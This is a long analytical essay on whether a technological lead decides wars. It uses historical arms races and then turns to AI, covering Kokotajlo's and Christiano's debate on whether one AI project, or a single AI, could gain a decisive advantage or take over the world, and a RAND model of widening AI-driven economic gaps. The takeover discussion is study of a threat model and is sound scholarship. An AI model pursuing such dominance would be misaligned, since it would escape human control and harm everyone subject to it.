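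In two of the battles Biddle studies, equipment was a poor guide to the result. In March 1918 the German army broke through British lines on the Somme with much the same kinds of weapons that had produced years of stalemate. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks than the Germans and massive air support, but the Germans had prepared a deep defence and stopped them within days.

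In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition destroyed much of the Iraqi army with very few losses. Biddle attributed this to the combination of advanced weapons and Iraqi mistakes. However, Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006) points out that he accepts that numbers and technology can sometimes overwhelm skill, and that the coalition's technology would probably have won in 1991 anyway.

Statistics on battles since 1600 partly support him. Jia and Skaperdas report a study by Rotte and Schmidt in which better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points and better morale by 27. Technology made no statistically significant difference. Increasing the attacker's numbers from twice to three times the defender's added only about 5 points.

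The historians who scored leadership and morale knew who had won, which may have influenced their scores, although another study found little sign of this. Most armies that fought each other probably had similar weapons, so the data may contain too few large technical leads to show their effect.

When both armies are skilled, slightly better weapons don't help either one much, so Biddle's argument supports the proportion premise. It counts against the premise when one army leaves itself exposed. The modern system also relies on hiding troops, so a technology that finds them could make even a skilled army vulnerable.

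MacKay notes that tanks in concealed, scattered positions can force the enemy to fire without aiming. Suppose Red has 100 hidden units, Blue has 100 in the open, and both sides lose units at the same rate at first. Blue's unaimed fire hits less often as Red's numbers fall, while Red can still aim at the units it sees. The equations are dR/dt = −bRB and dB/dt = −rR, with b equal to r/100 to make the initial losses equal. R − B²/200 then stays constant at 50, so Red has 50 units left when it destroys Blue's last one. That is more than it would have left if both sides could aim and Red's units were 20% more effective. Red would lose this advantage if Blue got an AI that could find Red's hidden units in satellite images, even if Blue's guns were no better.

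### Winning battles and controlling a country

An army can win every battle and still fail to control the country, as the Americans found in Iraq. The contest success function can't represent this well, because a side that commits nothing to the fight loses everything. Hirshleifer therefore also studied a version in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' commitments, x − y, instead of their ratio:

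first side's share = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here e is about 2.718, and k determines how much the difference matters. He thought this version suited wars in which the losing side has places to hide, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted. In one of his examples, the stronger side commits about 66 units of effort, and the weaker side commits none but still keeps 6.7% of whatever they are fighting over. Even without resistance, a conqueror has to put in effort to find and take everything of value.

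The effort of holding conquered territory affects whether one victory leads to the next. Hirshleifer argues in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000) that each success makes further success easier, so one party is likely to end up dominating the others unless decisiveness is fairly low. A conqueror that gains factories and recruits becomes stronger for its next war, but it may become weaker if it has to leave half its army behind to hold down the population.

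### Technologies in which a small lead counts most

A small lead is most likely to decide a war if it lets the leader do most of the damage before the enemy can withdraw, hide or change its methods. A weapon that disables most of an enemy's radars or its command network in the first hour might do this. The enemy would then fight the rest of the battle with fewer units able to shoot back, which is how a 20% edge grows in Lanchester's equations. A slightly better rifle doesn't have this effect, and neither does a slightly better drone if the defender learns from each raid.

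A small lead can also matter more when the enemy's forces share a weakness. Suppose a jammer has a 90% chance of stopping each of ten drones. If the drones have different designs and the chances are independent, it stops all ten only 35% of the time. If they run identical software, so that the jammer works on all of them or none, it stops all ten 90% of the time. A slightly better jammer could then stop a whole fleet. An army that put the same AI model in every drone would be taking this risk. It could reduce the risk by using several models, but it would have to test and maintain each one.

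## What followed earlier military breakthroughs

Even a lead large enough to decide a war does no harm if rivals always catch up before anyone uses it. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) argued that rivals of similar strength nearly always catch up in time. He distinguished quantitative races, in which states add to the weapons they already have, from qualitative races, in which they replace them with better kinds. A state that gets well ahead in numbers usually stays ahead, because it has more money or is more willing to spend it. Huntington thought qualitative races tend towards parity because the leader soon loses its lead.

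### Why new weapons might keep rivals level

Huntington compared a quantitative arms race to a marathon and a qualitative one to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line. When a new weapon makes an old one obsolete, the leader's large stock of the old weapon loses most of its value and everyone starts again near zero. The faster new weapons appear, the less time anyone has to build a lead in any one weapon.

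He also thought rivals tend to invent the same things at about the same time. Before the First World War, private firms developed most weapons and sold them to any government that would pay. Governments later took over much of the research and kept it secret, but scientists working separately on the same problem still tended to reach the same answer.

His other reason was that a modern weapon takes years to get from design to mass production, and in that time the news leaks out and the rival can start its own programme. He mentioned the Confederate ironclad *Merrimac*, which "reigned supreme for a day" in the American Civil War. It destroyed two wooden Union warships on 8 March 1862. But the Union had known about it for months and had built its own ironclad, the *Monitor*, which arrived that night and fought the *Merrimac* to a draw the next morning.

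These arguments support the access and time premises, but not the proportion premise. Huntington accepted that a new weapon could put the weaker side ahead for a while, and a short lead may be enough for an attacker who is ready to use it. The length of a lead also depends on what counts as the same weapon. Huntington noted that the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb in 1953, only ten months after the United States, but that bomb had a different and much less powerful design. The Soviet Union did not test one that worked like the American bomb until November 1955, three years after the American test.

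Other writers found qualitative races more alarming. According to *The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (Jennings, 1974), the French sociologist Raymond Aron saw them as the main threat to coexistence between the superpowers. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its director, Jeremy Stone, objected that if the West was ahead, the Soviet Union only had to wait until it caught up, but if the Soviet Union ever pulled ahead, its leaders might not give the West the same chance. His point is that a country's ability to catch up may depend on its rival's restraint as well as its own skill.

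### A test on the Cold War

Jennings, a colonel at the American National War College, tested the thesis on the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. He first defined two kinds of race in measurable terms. A quantitative race required a state's arms to grow by an average of at least 5% a year for three years or more, its rival's arms to grow correspondingly, and fear to rise. A qualitative race required new weapons to make the old ones obsolete about every five years. He then compared military budgets, troop numbers, nuclear forces and American opinion polls from 1945 to 1973.

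Jennings found an intense quantitative race from 1949 to 1953 and possibly a milder one from 1961 to 1968. Long-range nuclear forces went through six revolutionary changes in 28 years, which met his definition of a qualitative race. As the competition became more qualitative, Americans became less afraid of war and the two sides reached rough nuclear parity. He gave the thesis only qualified support, because the calm had other possible causes. The Soviet Union had moved forces to its border with China, and each superpower knew that the other could destroy it.

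His figures also suggest that the two sides did not reach parity in the way the thesis predicts. The Soviet Union passed the United States in the number of long-range bombers and missiles in 1970, but its weapons were still less advanced and carried fewer warheads. It made up for lower quality with larger numbers. If it had relied on new inventions to restore the balance, as the comparison with hundred-yard dashes implies, it might have stayed behind.

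### Steam and iron warships, 1841 to 1866

For almost a century before 1841, France kept its navy at about two-thirds of Britain's strength. It then began a naval race that lasted 25 years. In 1850 it launched the *Napoléon*, a 92-gun battleship with a steam-driven propeller. Britain had no comparable ship until it launched the *Agamemnon* two years later.

One excellent ship did not give France a better fleet. In early 1852 the French navy estimated that Britain had ten steam battleships with propellers, afloat or under construction, and that France had three, as Weapons and Warfare's *An Anglo-French squadron of steamers bombards Odessa* recounts. France then concentrated on steam while Britain also maintained a much larger sailing fleet, and by 1858 they had the same number of steam battleships. France next turned to ironclads, wooden or iron ships with armoured sides, and got ahead again.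 Huntington gives these counts:

| Date | Ships counted | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Sailing battleships | 45 | 73 |
| 1858 | Steam battleships | 29 | 29 |
| 1861 | Steam battleships afloat | 35 | 53 |
| May 1861 | Ironclads built or under construction | 15 | 7 |
| February 1863 | Ironclads ready for action | 4 | 4 |
| 1866 | Ironclads | 13 | 19 |

France had a large lead over Britain in ironclads only if unfinished ships are counted. In May 1861 it had built or was building more than twice as many as Britain, but most of the French ships were years from completion. StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870*, a popular history, counts the ships in service and never puts France more than one ahead. By its count, France had five and Britain had four in 1862, and France had five and Britain had eleven in 1864.

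British leaders could not be sure of this at the time. In February 1861 the admirals on the Admiralty's board warned that France might control the Channel by the following spring. The Duke of Somerset, the minister in charge of the navy, feared that France would soon have 16 ironclads ready and Britain only seven. Both forecasts assumed that French dockyards would finish ships much faster than they did.

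The naval historian Andrew Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, argues that Britain deliberately let France go first. Britain had a far larger shipbuilding industry and expected to out-build France whenever it had to. It also had time to experiment. The Admiralty delayed its largest orders until it better understood the new ships, then had five half-finished wooden battleships converted to ironclads. The first was finished in 1863, two years before any of the French ships it was meant to counter. Huntington blames the same delays on a conservative navy's attachment to wood, which he says led to "close shaves". Lambert and Huntington agree that Britain's industry rescued it, but disagree about how much of this Britain had planned.

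France used its lead in ironclads only to make threats. Emperor Napoleon III wanted British support for changing Europe's borders, and his ironclads were meant to attack the dockyards on which the Royal Navy depended. In 1860 his ambassador warned Britain that its dockyards would not survive if it opposed France over the future of what is now Romania. Such threats require publicity, so France made little effort to hide its new ships, and Britain had detailed drawings of them. The British government responded by building ironclads and borrowing money to fortify the dockyards.

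The race ended mainly because France could not afford it. In December 1861 Napoleon gave up the power to raise extra money without consulting parliament, and the ten ironclads he had ordered in 1860 were not finished until 1865 to 1867. By then British guns could pierce any French armour, while French guns could do little against British armour. The new weapons had produced parity for a few years, but after 1866 the two navies returned to roughly the old ratio of three to two, with Britain, the richer state, ahead again.

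### HMS *Dreadnought* and when a leader should hold back

Britain's usual policy in the nineteenth century was never to introduce a warship that would make its own fleet obsolete. If a rival did so, Britain would copy the ship and build more of them. The risk in this policy depends on how early the rival starts and how fast each side can build. Suppose the rival starts T years before the leader and builds f ships a year, while the leader, once it starts, builds l a year, which is more than f. The rival will be fT ships ahead when the leader starts, and the leader will draw level after

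fT / (l − f) years.

If the rival starts two years early and builds three ships a year, it will be six ships ahead when the leader begins. A leader that builds five a year will catch up in three years, but one that builds four a year will need six. A leader with much larger shipyards therefore loses little by waiting, provided the rival doesn't attack in the meantime.

Admiral Sir John Fisher abandoned this policy after he became head of the Royal Navy in 1904. HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, had ten heavy guns, when most battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. It made all existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's. Britain had 63 of these older ships to Germany's 26, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. By 1908 Britain had authorised twelve of the new ships, known as dreadnoughts, and Germany had authorised nine, a ratio of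 only 1.3 to 1. Many Germans welcomed Fisher's decision because it gave them a chance at parity.

Huntington thought Fisher was right, because other navies were about to build such ships anyway. The United States authorised two in March 1905, and Germany was moving towards building them too. By going first, Britain avoided a repeat of the 1850s, when it had to catch up with France. Germany's first dreadnoughts entered service in late 1909, so for nearly three years Germany had no comparable battleship at sea. It also had to enlarge the Kiel Canal before its new ships could use it. Germany came closest to matching Britain in 1911, when it had 64% of Britain's strength in dreadnoughts and battlecruisers.

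The lead gave Britain a chance to attack the German fleet, but Britain did not take it. Some prominent Britons talked of "Copenhagening" the fleet, a reference to 1807, when Britain bombarded Copenhagen and carried off most of Denmark's navy. The Germans feared such an attack several times, but the British government never seriously considered one. Germany therefore had time to build its own dreadnoughts, and Britain stayed ahead because it could pay for more ships.

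The political scientist Leo Blanken and the economist Jason Lepore have argued that a dominant state can sometimes keep its lead longer by innovating more slowly. Blanken (2017) applied the idea to American military research in *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'*. A new weapon may devalue the leader's existing stock and show rivals what to build, so in the long run the leader may gain less from a breakthrough than its weaker rivals do.

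Holding back makes most sense for a leader that has a large stock of existing weapons, can detect a rival's programme early and can out-build it. Britain met these conditions in 1858. In 1904 its rivals were so close to building dreadnoughts that it could no longer preserve the value of its old fleet by waiting. A leader that misjudges how close its rivals are could fall well behind and have to rely on them not to attack before it caught up. The risk is greater for a weapon that a rival can build in secret than for a battleship, which takes years to build in a shipyard that spies can watch.

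### The Musket Wars

In the early nineteenth century, Māori tribes in northern New Zealand got muskets by trading with European ships, years before the tribes farther south had them. Until then, fighting between tribes had been occasional and had usually killed few people. The tribes with muskets began to raid those without them, destroying some, enslaving many people and driving others from their land. Bas and Coe report in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) that the wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. The population estimates are very uncertain because nobody had taken a census before the wars and European diseases were also killing people.

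Around 1807 the Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, took a few muskets into battle at Moremonui against the neighbouring Ngāti Whātua, but these were not enough to prevent a heavy defeat. The Ngāti Whātua ambushed the Ngāpuhi and charged while they were reloading. Hongi Hika, who survived, became a war leader. In 1820 he travelled to England, where he received many gifts, and on the way home he exchanged most of them in Sydney for several hundred muskets. From 1821 he led a series of devastating raids.

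The lead was brief, because European traders would sell muskets to anyone with flax or potatoes to offer. In 1822 Hongi's men attacked the Waikato tribes at Mātakitaki, where hundreds of people died, many of them crushed in a ditch as they fled the unfamiliar guns. By the end of 1831 the Waikato had plenty of muskets and were using them to storm a fort in Taranaki, on the west coast, and kill or capture most of the people inside. Māori also redesigned their forts with trenches and earthworks to protect defenders from bullets. As more tribes acquired guns and better forts, attacking became more dangerous, and the wars died down.

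In less than ten years, the Waikato had gone from victims to attackers. But the access and time premises were both false for the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. They numbered perhaps 1,700, had no guns and followed an ancient law against killing. In 1835, two tribes whom the fighting had driven out of Taranaki sailed to the islands, killed some of the Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862, only about 100 Moriori were left.

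Bas and Coe suggest that the tribes that got muskets early attacked partly because they expected others to get them soon and wanted to use their advantage while it lasted. They infer this mainly from a mathematical model, and give little direct evidence of what the chiefs were thinking. Revenge for earlier defeats was also an important motive. Hongi's people returned in 1825 and defeated the Ngāti Whātua, who had beaten them at Moremonui. Potatoes, another European import, made long raids easier because warriors could carry more food or find it on the way. Muskets may therefore have made old quarrels deadlier without causing every attack.

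### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but for most of that time it had very few. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives these totals:

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 |
| 1946 | 11 |
| 1947 | 32 |
| 1948 | 110 |
| 1949 | 235 |

Weapons and Warfare gives lower counts, with parts for perhaps seven bombs in mid-1947, about 25 in mid-1948 and some 50 in mid-1949. The sources may differ partly because they counted at different times of year, when the stockpile was growing quickly, and partly because they count unassembled parts differently. Washington released official figures for 1946 to 1961 only in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, so earlier writers had to rely on estimates.

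By any of these counts, the United States spent most of the monopoly with too few bombs to carry out its own plans. In September 1945 its air force calculated that it needed at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, to cripple an enemy the size of the Soviet Union. By Gartner's figures, the country did not have 123 until 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

Delivering the bombs would also have been difficult. They weighed over five tons each, and trained technicians needed almost a day to assemble one. Until 1948 only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

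The lead was therefore too small for a quick victory, partly by the government's own choice. After the war, the United States sent most of its soldiers home and was slow to build up its atomic forces. Once the Korean War began, it greatly expanded both its army and its nuclear arsenal in only about two years. Bas and Coe argue that it could have done the same between 1946 and 1948.

Historians disagree about why it did not. Some emphasise how destructive a war would have been, especially for Western Europe, which Soviet forces could have invaded. Others think that American leaders found an unprovoked attack immoral, or expected voters to. In June 1946 President Harry Truman wrote himself a note that included the words "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand" and proposed dropping one on Stalin, but he never tried to carry it out.

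Bas and Coe add that American officials thought they had more time. Through the late 1940s, intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet test by about 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. It came in August 1949. The agencies had little information about the Soviet programme and did not know how much Soviet spies had learned about the American one. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and others had passed on details of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. A defender that hides its progress may therefore gain time in two ways, because it catches up sooner and the leader sees no need to hurry. Bas and Coe acknowledge that their model cannot show whether this mistake mattered more than the cost of a war or moral objections to one.

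American leaders gained less influence from their nuclear monopoly than one might expect. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. Bas and Coe think it still avoided provoking the United States into war, and became bolder once it had its own bomb, for example by supporting North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. The Berlin blockade fits this pattern poorly, but Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city, perhaps partly for fear of the bomb.

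Huntington called the monopoly a rare exception, because the United States had developed the bomb for an earlier war and carried it into a new rivalry. This explains why the lead was so large, but such a lead could happen again if another state entered a rivalry with a weapon or technology it had developed for some other purpose.

The Soviet test did not produce parity either. The United States had 369 bombs in 1950 by Gartner's count, while the Soviet Union had only a handful and no bomber that could reach most American cities and return. The American advantage in usable weapons was probably larger in the years after the monopoly ended than at any time during it. The Soviet Union had taken four years to get its first bomb, and according to Jennings, it did not overtake the United States in bombers and missiles until 1970, two decades later.

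### Whether the leads were too small or nobody used them

When a follower catches up in peacetime, the leader may have been too weak to defeat it, or may have decided not to try. The difference matters a great deal for the symmetry argument, since in the second case the follower survived only because of a decision that another government might not have made.

The French lead in ironclads was probably too small for an attack on Britain. In 1862 Napoleon III might have done serious damage to Portsmouth, but with five ironclads to Britain's four he could not have counted on controlling the Channel for long. Britain's lead over Germany after 1906 was large enough for an attack, but its fleet had been far stronger than Germany's even before it built the *Dreadnought*. The British case is therefore better evidence about British policy than about whether a new weapon can overturn the military balance.

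The atomic bomb is harder to classify. In 1946 the United States had about ten bombs, too few to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union quickly. By 1950 it had hundreds, and the Soviet Union had almost no way to retaliate against American territory. An all-out American attack would have caused enormous destruction, although the Soviet army might still have occupied much of Western Europe. The United States never launched one, so nobody knows whether its lead was decisive by 1950.

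New Zealand is the only case in which the side with a large technical lead used it in a series of wars, and many of the victims did not survive to catch up. The wars show that a lead can be decisive even when the technology is spreading quickly. They are a less reliable guide to conflicts between great powers, because a modern state has more ways to respond than the tribes did, which had no factories and could get muskets only if a ship arrived.

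The choice of cases can make catching up look more common than it is. Huntington studied arms races between states of roughly equal strength, most of which had strong industries, and such states are the best able to catch up. A race also has to last several rounds to show a tendency towards parity. The 1987 reprint's editors calculated that the races that ended in war had lasted about five years on average, while those that petered out had lasted 20. A state that lost a war early in a race had little chance to show that it could catch up.

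Austria is an example of a great power that did not catch up in time. Prussia had used the needle gun, a rifle that loads from the back, since the 1840s, and Austria knew about it. In 1866 most Austrian soldiers still had rifles that loaded from the front, which took several times as long to reload and were awkward to load lying down. Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks and expelled it from German politics. Faster troop movements and better commanders also helped Prussia win, though Austria had better artillery. Austria could easily have bought or copied a rifle that loaded from the back years before the war, but it did not adopt one until 1867.

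People can also make the opposite mistake by remembering only the new weapons that succeeded. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine gas near Ypres in Belgium and opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line. The army had treated the attack largely as an experiment and had too few reserves nearby to exploit the gap. Allied soldiers had simple masks within days, and Britain used chlorine against the Germans that September.

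## Whether a lead in AI would close or widen

Owning an ironclad did not help France design the next one, so its early lead did not help it get further ahead. AI may be different, because a company can use a good model to help build a better one. If that help is large enough, a lead in AI could widen by itself.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Christiano expected AI to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In 2018 he argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one. That AI would already be valuable, so companies would use it widely and the economy would speed up before the better one arrived. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

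If he is right, a project with a very strong AI will face rivals that already have fairly strong ones. All of them will use AI to speed up their research, and together they will make far more discoveries than any one of them. So it seems that no project could pull far ahead unless it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined.

### Kokotajlo's thirty-year lead

In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's comparison for the sake of argument, but still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world.

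He borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use. If draws are ignored, a player rated d points above an opponent has this chance of winning:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 400-point lead therefore gives a 91% chance of winning. Kokotajlo rated states by their ability to win wars. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, and that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them a 15% chance. He also guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world of 1910.

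Elo ratings are a form of the contest success function. A 400-point lead means that x^m is ten times y^m, where x and y are the two sides' strengths and m is the decisiveness. To have that lead, a state would need ten times its opponent's strength if the decisiveness were 1, but only about 26% more strength than its opponent if it were 10.

Kokotajlo's evidence was mostly about weapons. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier.

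One reader objected that Germany would have arrived in 1910 without the foreign trade that supplied its army. Its reserves of fuel and munitions were small, and the industry of 1910 could not have replenished them, so its tanks would soon have stopped. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and adapted the captured factories within a year or two. Nobody can settle this, but an AI company decades ahead in software would similarly depend on the chip factories and power stations of its own time.

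Another reader pointed out that the 30-year figure applies to large states. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year would account for about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had an even smaller share of Mexico's wealth and people when he landed in 1519, but ruled the country within three years. The example is weaker than it looks because tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought alongside Cortés and smallpox killed many of his opponents.

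Kokotajlo reasoned that if a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, a shorter one should be enough when progress is faster. The equivalent lead would be three years at 10 times the pace and just under four months at 100 times. He imagined a leader that starts a year ahead and loses half of that to spies and leaks. He equated the remaining six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, but his own conversion gives 5 to 50. Six months would match a 30-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era. By this reckoning, the few months that now separate the leading AI companies from their rivals would be decisive only towards the top of Christiano's range.

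### How a leader could pull ahead by hoarding

Kokotajlo thought a project could get ahead of all the others without out-innovating the rest of the world combined, because it could use their discoveries as well as its own. Suppose nine projects each make 10 discoveries a year and publish them all, while a tenth makes 12 and keeps them secret. After a year, the nine can each use 90 discoveries and the tenth can use 102. After five years the totals are 450 and 510, so the tenth project's lead has grown from 12 discoveries to 60, even though it makes only about 12% of all discoveries. If projects also work faster when they have more discoveries to build on, the lead grows faster.

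To keep this up, the leader has to protect its secrets. Kokotajlo expected successful spying to increase only slightly as research sped up, because the same kinds of people would still be working in the same kinds of organisations. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery secret, but he thought an AI company would leak much less than a whole economy.

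The atomic comparison makes a lead in AI look more secure than it is, because the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium for its stolen design, whereas stolen model weights are ready to run. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which only a company at the top level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Most observers put AI companies at level two or three. A thief might still need months to learn to use a stolen model as well as its makers do, though AI could shorten that time.

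Rivals could also share their discoveries with one another and withhold them from the leader. Kokotajlo doubted that they would manage it, because he thought AI research depended on a few talented people talking face to face, which is harder to organise across an alliance than trade is. A large alliance would also have more people who might leak its secrets. He expected two or three alliances of almost equal strength rather than one uniting everybody against the leader. But such alliances would hold one another in check, which is close to what his opponents had predicted.

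Christiano's main objection was about money and computing power. A company that hoards its technology should fall behind those that sell theirs, because they can spend the proceeds on more computers and research. A company also couldn't easily own more computers than everyone else combined, because it would then account for a large share of the world's spending. Christiano thought anything that big would be more like a coalition of states than a project.

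Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind, now part of Google DeepMind, was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time and its parent company kept paying. He later accepted that this might not work in a booming economy, where investors who could afford the leading project one year might be relatively poor a few years later. He suggested that a government could instead tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project. A reader proposed the simpler solution of selling the use of an AI but keeping its methods secret, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI companies do roughly this in 2026, although selling access gives away some of their lead to rivals who use distillation.

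### The flaw that Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo came to think that his biggest mistake, which his critics missed, was treating a lead in discoveries as a lead in time. If the leader has 10 discoveries that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 a year, the leader is one year ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 100 a year and can make up the same 10 in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would then need 100 discoveries that the follower lacks.

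*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares two AI projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If both projects get most of their progress from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them then grows only slightly while both go much faster, so the second car ends up much less than three seconds behind.

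Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. A reader then asked whether the ability to dominate others might depend on the lead in discoveries rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "maybe". On his own assumptions, the time lead needed for dominance also shrinks as research speeds up. If everyone becomes ten times faster and the leader's hoard of discoveries stays the same, its time lead and the time lead it needs both shrink tenfold, so it is as far from dominance as before. The original argument still fails, because a project that starts with a three-year lead at the industrial pace would have to make its hoard ten times larger to match a 30-year lead at that pace.

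The size of the hoard depends on how much of the research the leader does itself. Suppose the leader makes a fraction s of all discoveries and hides them, while everyone else publishes. The follower can then use only a fraction 1 − s of all discoveries, and must multiply its stock of them by 1/(1 − s) to reach the leader's present position. If the total number of discoveries doubles every year, a leader that does 10% of the research is about eight weeks ahead, and one that does 30% is about six months ahead. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

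### RAND's model of a widening lead

Kokotajlo's model counts discoveries but leaves out what the leader earns from them. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models a leading and a following economy in which AI can do any job a person can. It tracks three gaps between them: how much better the leader's AI is (the technology gap, x), how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI (the deployment gap, z), and how much more computing capacity the leader has (the hardware gap, h).

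Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 therefore means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Once any initial head start has faded, and with the notation slightly simplified, the gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = ax + b × (the smaller of z and h)

dz/dt = cx − kz − s × (the amount by which z exceeds h, if any)

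dh/dt = my − nh

Here y is the income gap, which grows with the other gaps. The most important number is a, which is negative if the follower catches up in technology when nothing else interferes, and positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research so much that its technological lead grows by itself. The number b measures how much an AI improves through wide use, and c measures how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use. The numbers k and n measure the follower's tendency to catch up in deployment and in hardware, respectively. A shortage of hardware holds back deployment at a rate s, and m measures how strongly extra income increases investment in hardware.

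If there is enough hardware, the lead widens when

ak + bc > 0

Suppose a is −0.2 and k is 0.2, so that the follower catches up quite quickly in both technology and deployment. If b and c are both 0.1, the sum is −0.03 and the gaps shrink by about 10% a year. If b and c are both 0.3, the sum is 0.05 and the gaps grow by about 10% a year. Because the gaps are logarithms, a twofold lead in income growing at that rate would become a hundredfold lead in about 19 years. The lead widens in this example even though a is negative, because using AI improves it faster than the follower can copy the improvements.

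The leader can widen its lead even when chips are scarce. It can spend its higher income on more chips, use them to run more AI, and learn from that use how to improve its technology, which raises its income again. When chips are scarce and investment responds quickly to profits, the lead widens if bm > −a(n − m). The follower may then be unable to afford a response. With a hundredfold income gap, a leader that spent 10% of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

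### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3 to 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to profits. In about a fifth of the runs, the two economies converged. The share in which the leader became at least a hundred times richer within 20 years was much larger:

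| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs the lead was widening, but so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, but it hardly changed how often the two economies converged.

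Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive a, meaning that AI progress reinforced itself. This result depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for a. He drew it from between −0.3 and 0.5 with every value equally likely, so it was positive in five-eighths of draws. Given his ranges for the other parameters, a positive a always makes the lead widen, so most of the runs that diverged were bound to do so before the simulation started.

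The results depend heavily on whether a is positive, meaning that progress is self-reinforcing. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive a, and 1,942 of those, or roughly 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, more than half converged and only 82, about 5%, reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma's overall figure of 51% therefore reflects a five-in-eight chance of self-reinforcing progress. If that chance were one in five, the same simulations would give a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time.

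Sytsma's upper limit for a is also questionable. It starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, which adds about 1.4 a year to the natural logarithm of efficiency. Sytsma supposed that automated researchers would make the leader's software progress four times as fast, adding another 4.2 a year. He then assumed that half of this addition would matter for the technology's overall quality and that the leader would keep a quarter of the resulting advantage after the follower copied its work, which leaves about 0.5.

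The estimate of 0.5 is the amount by which the gap should grow each year, but the simulations multiply a by the size of the gap, x. The two calculations agree only when x is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When it is 100 times as good, the simulated gap widens 4.6 times as fast as the estimate implies. This could be right if a larger lead makes automated research work even better, but the estimate doesn't show that.

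Sytsma also examined whether a follower could recover after the leader became five times richer. He simulated a strong attempt to slow the leader's research, restrict its chips and limit its investment. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12% of the cases with it. Starting earlier generally helped more than trying harder later. Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it, although some runs took as little as three years. In the fastest cases, a follower that needed several years to recognise the danger and act could be too late.

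Income is not the same as military power. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of the American one, yet its nuclear weapons make attacking it extremely dangerous. Sytsma says that his model does not show whether a richer economy could coerce a poorer one. The model also leaves out alliances, so neither the leader nor the follower can pool resources with other countries. He adds that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would eventually stop widening, though it might be very large by then.

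### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The simulations depend heavily on whether AI progress reinforces itself, and experts disagree about that. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the paper, some observers expect fully automated AI research to speed up progress greatly, while others see AI as an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers already use.

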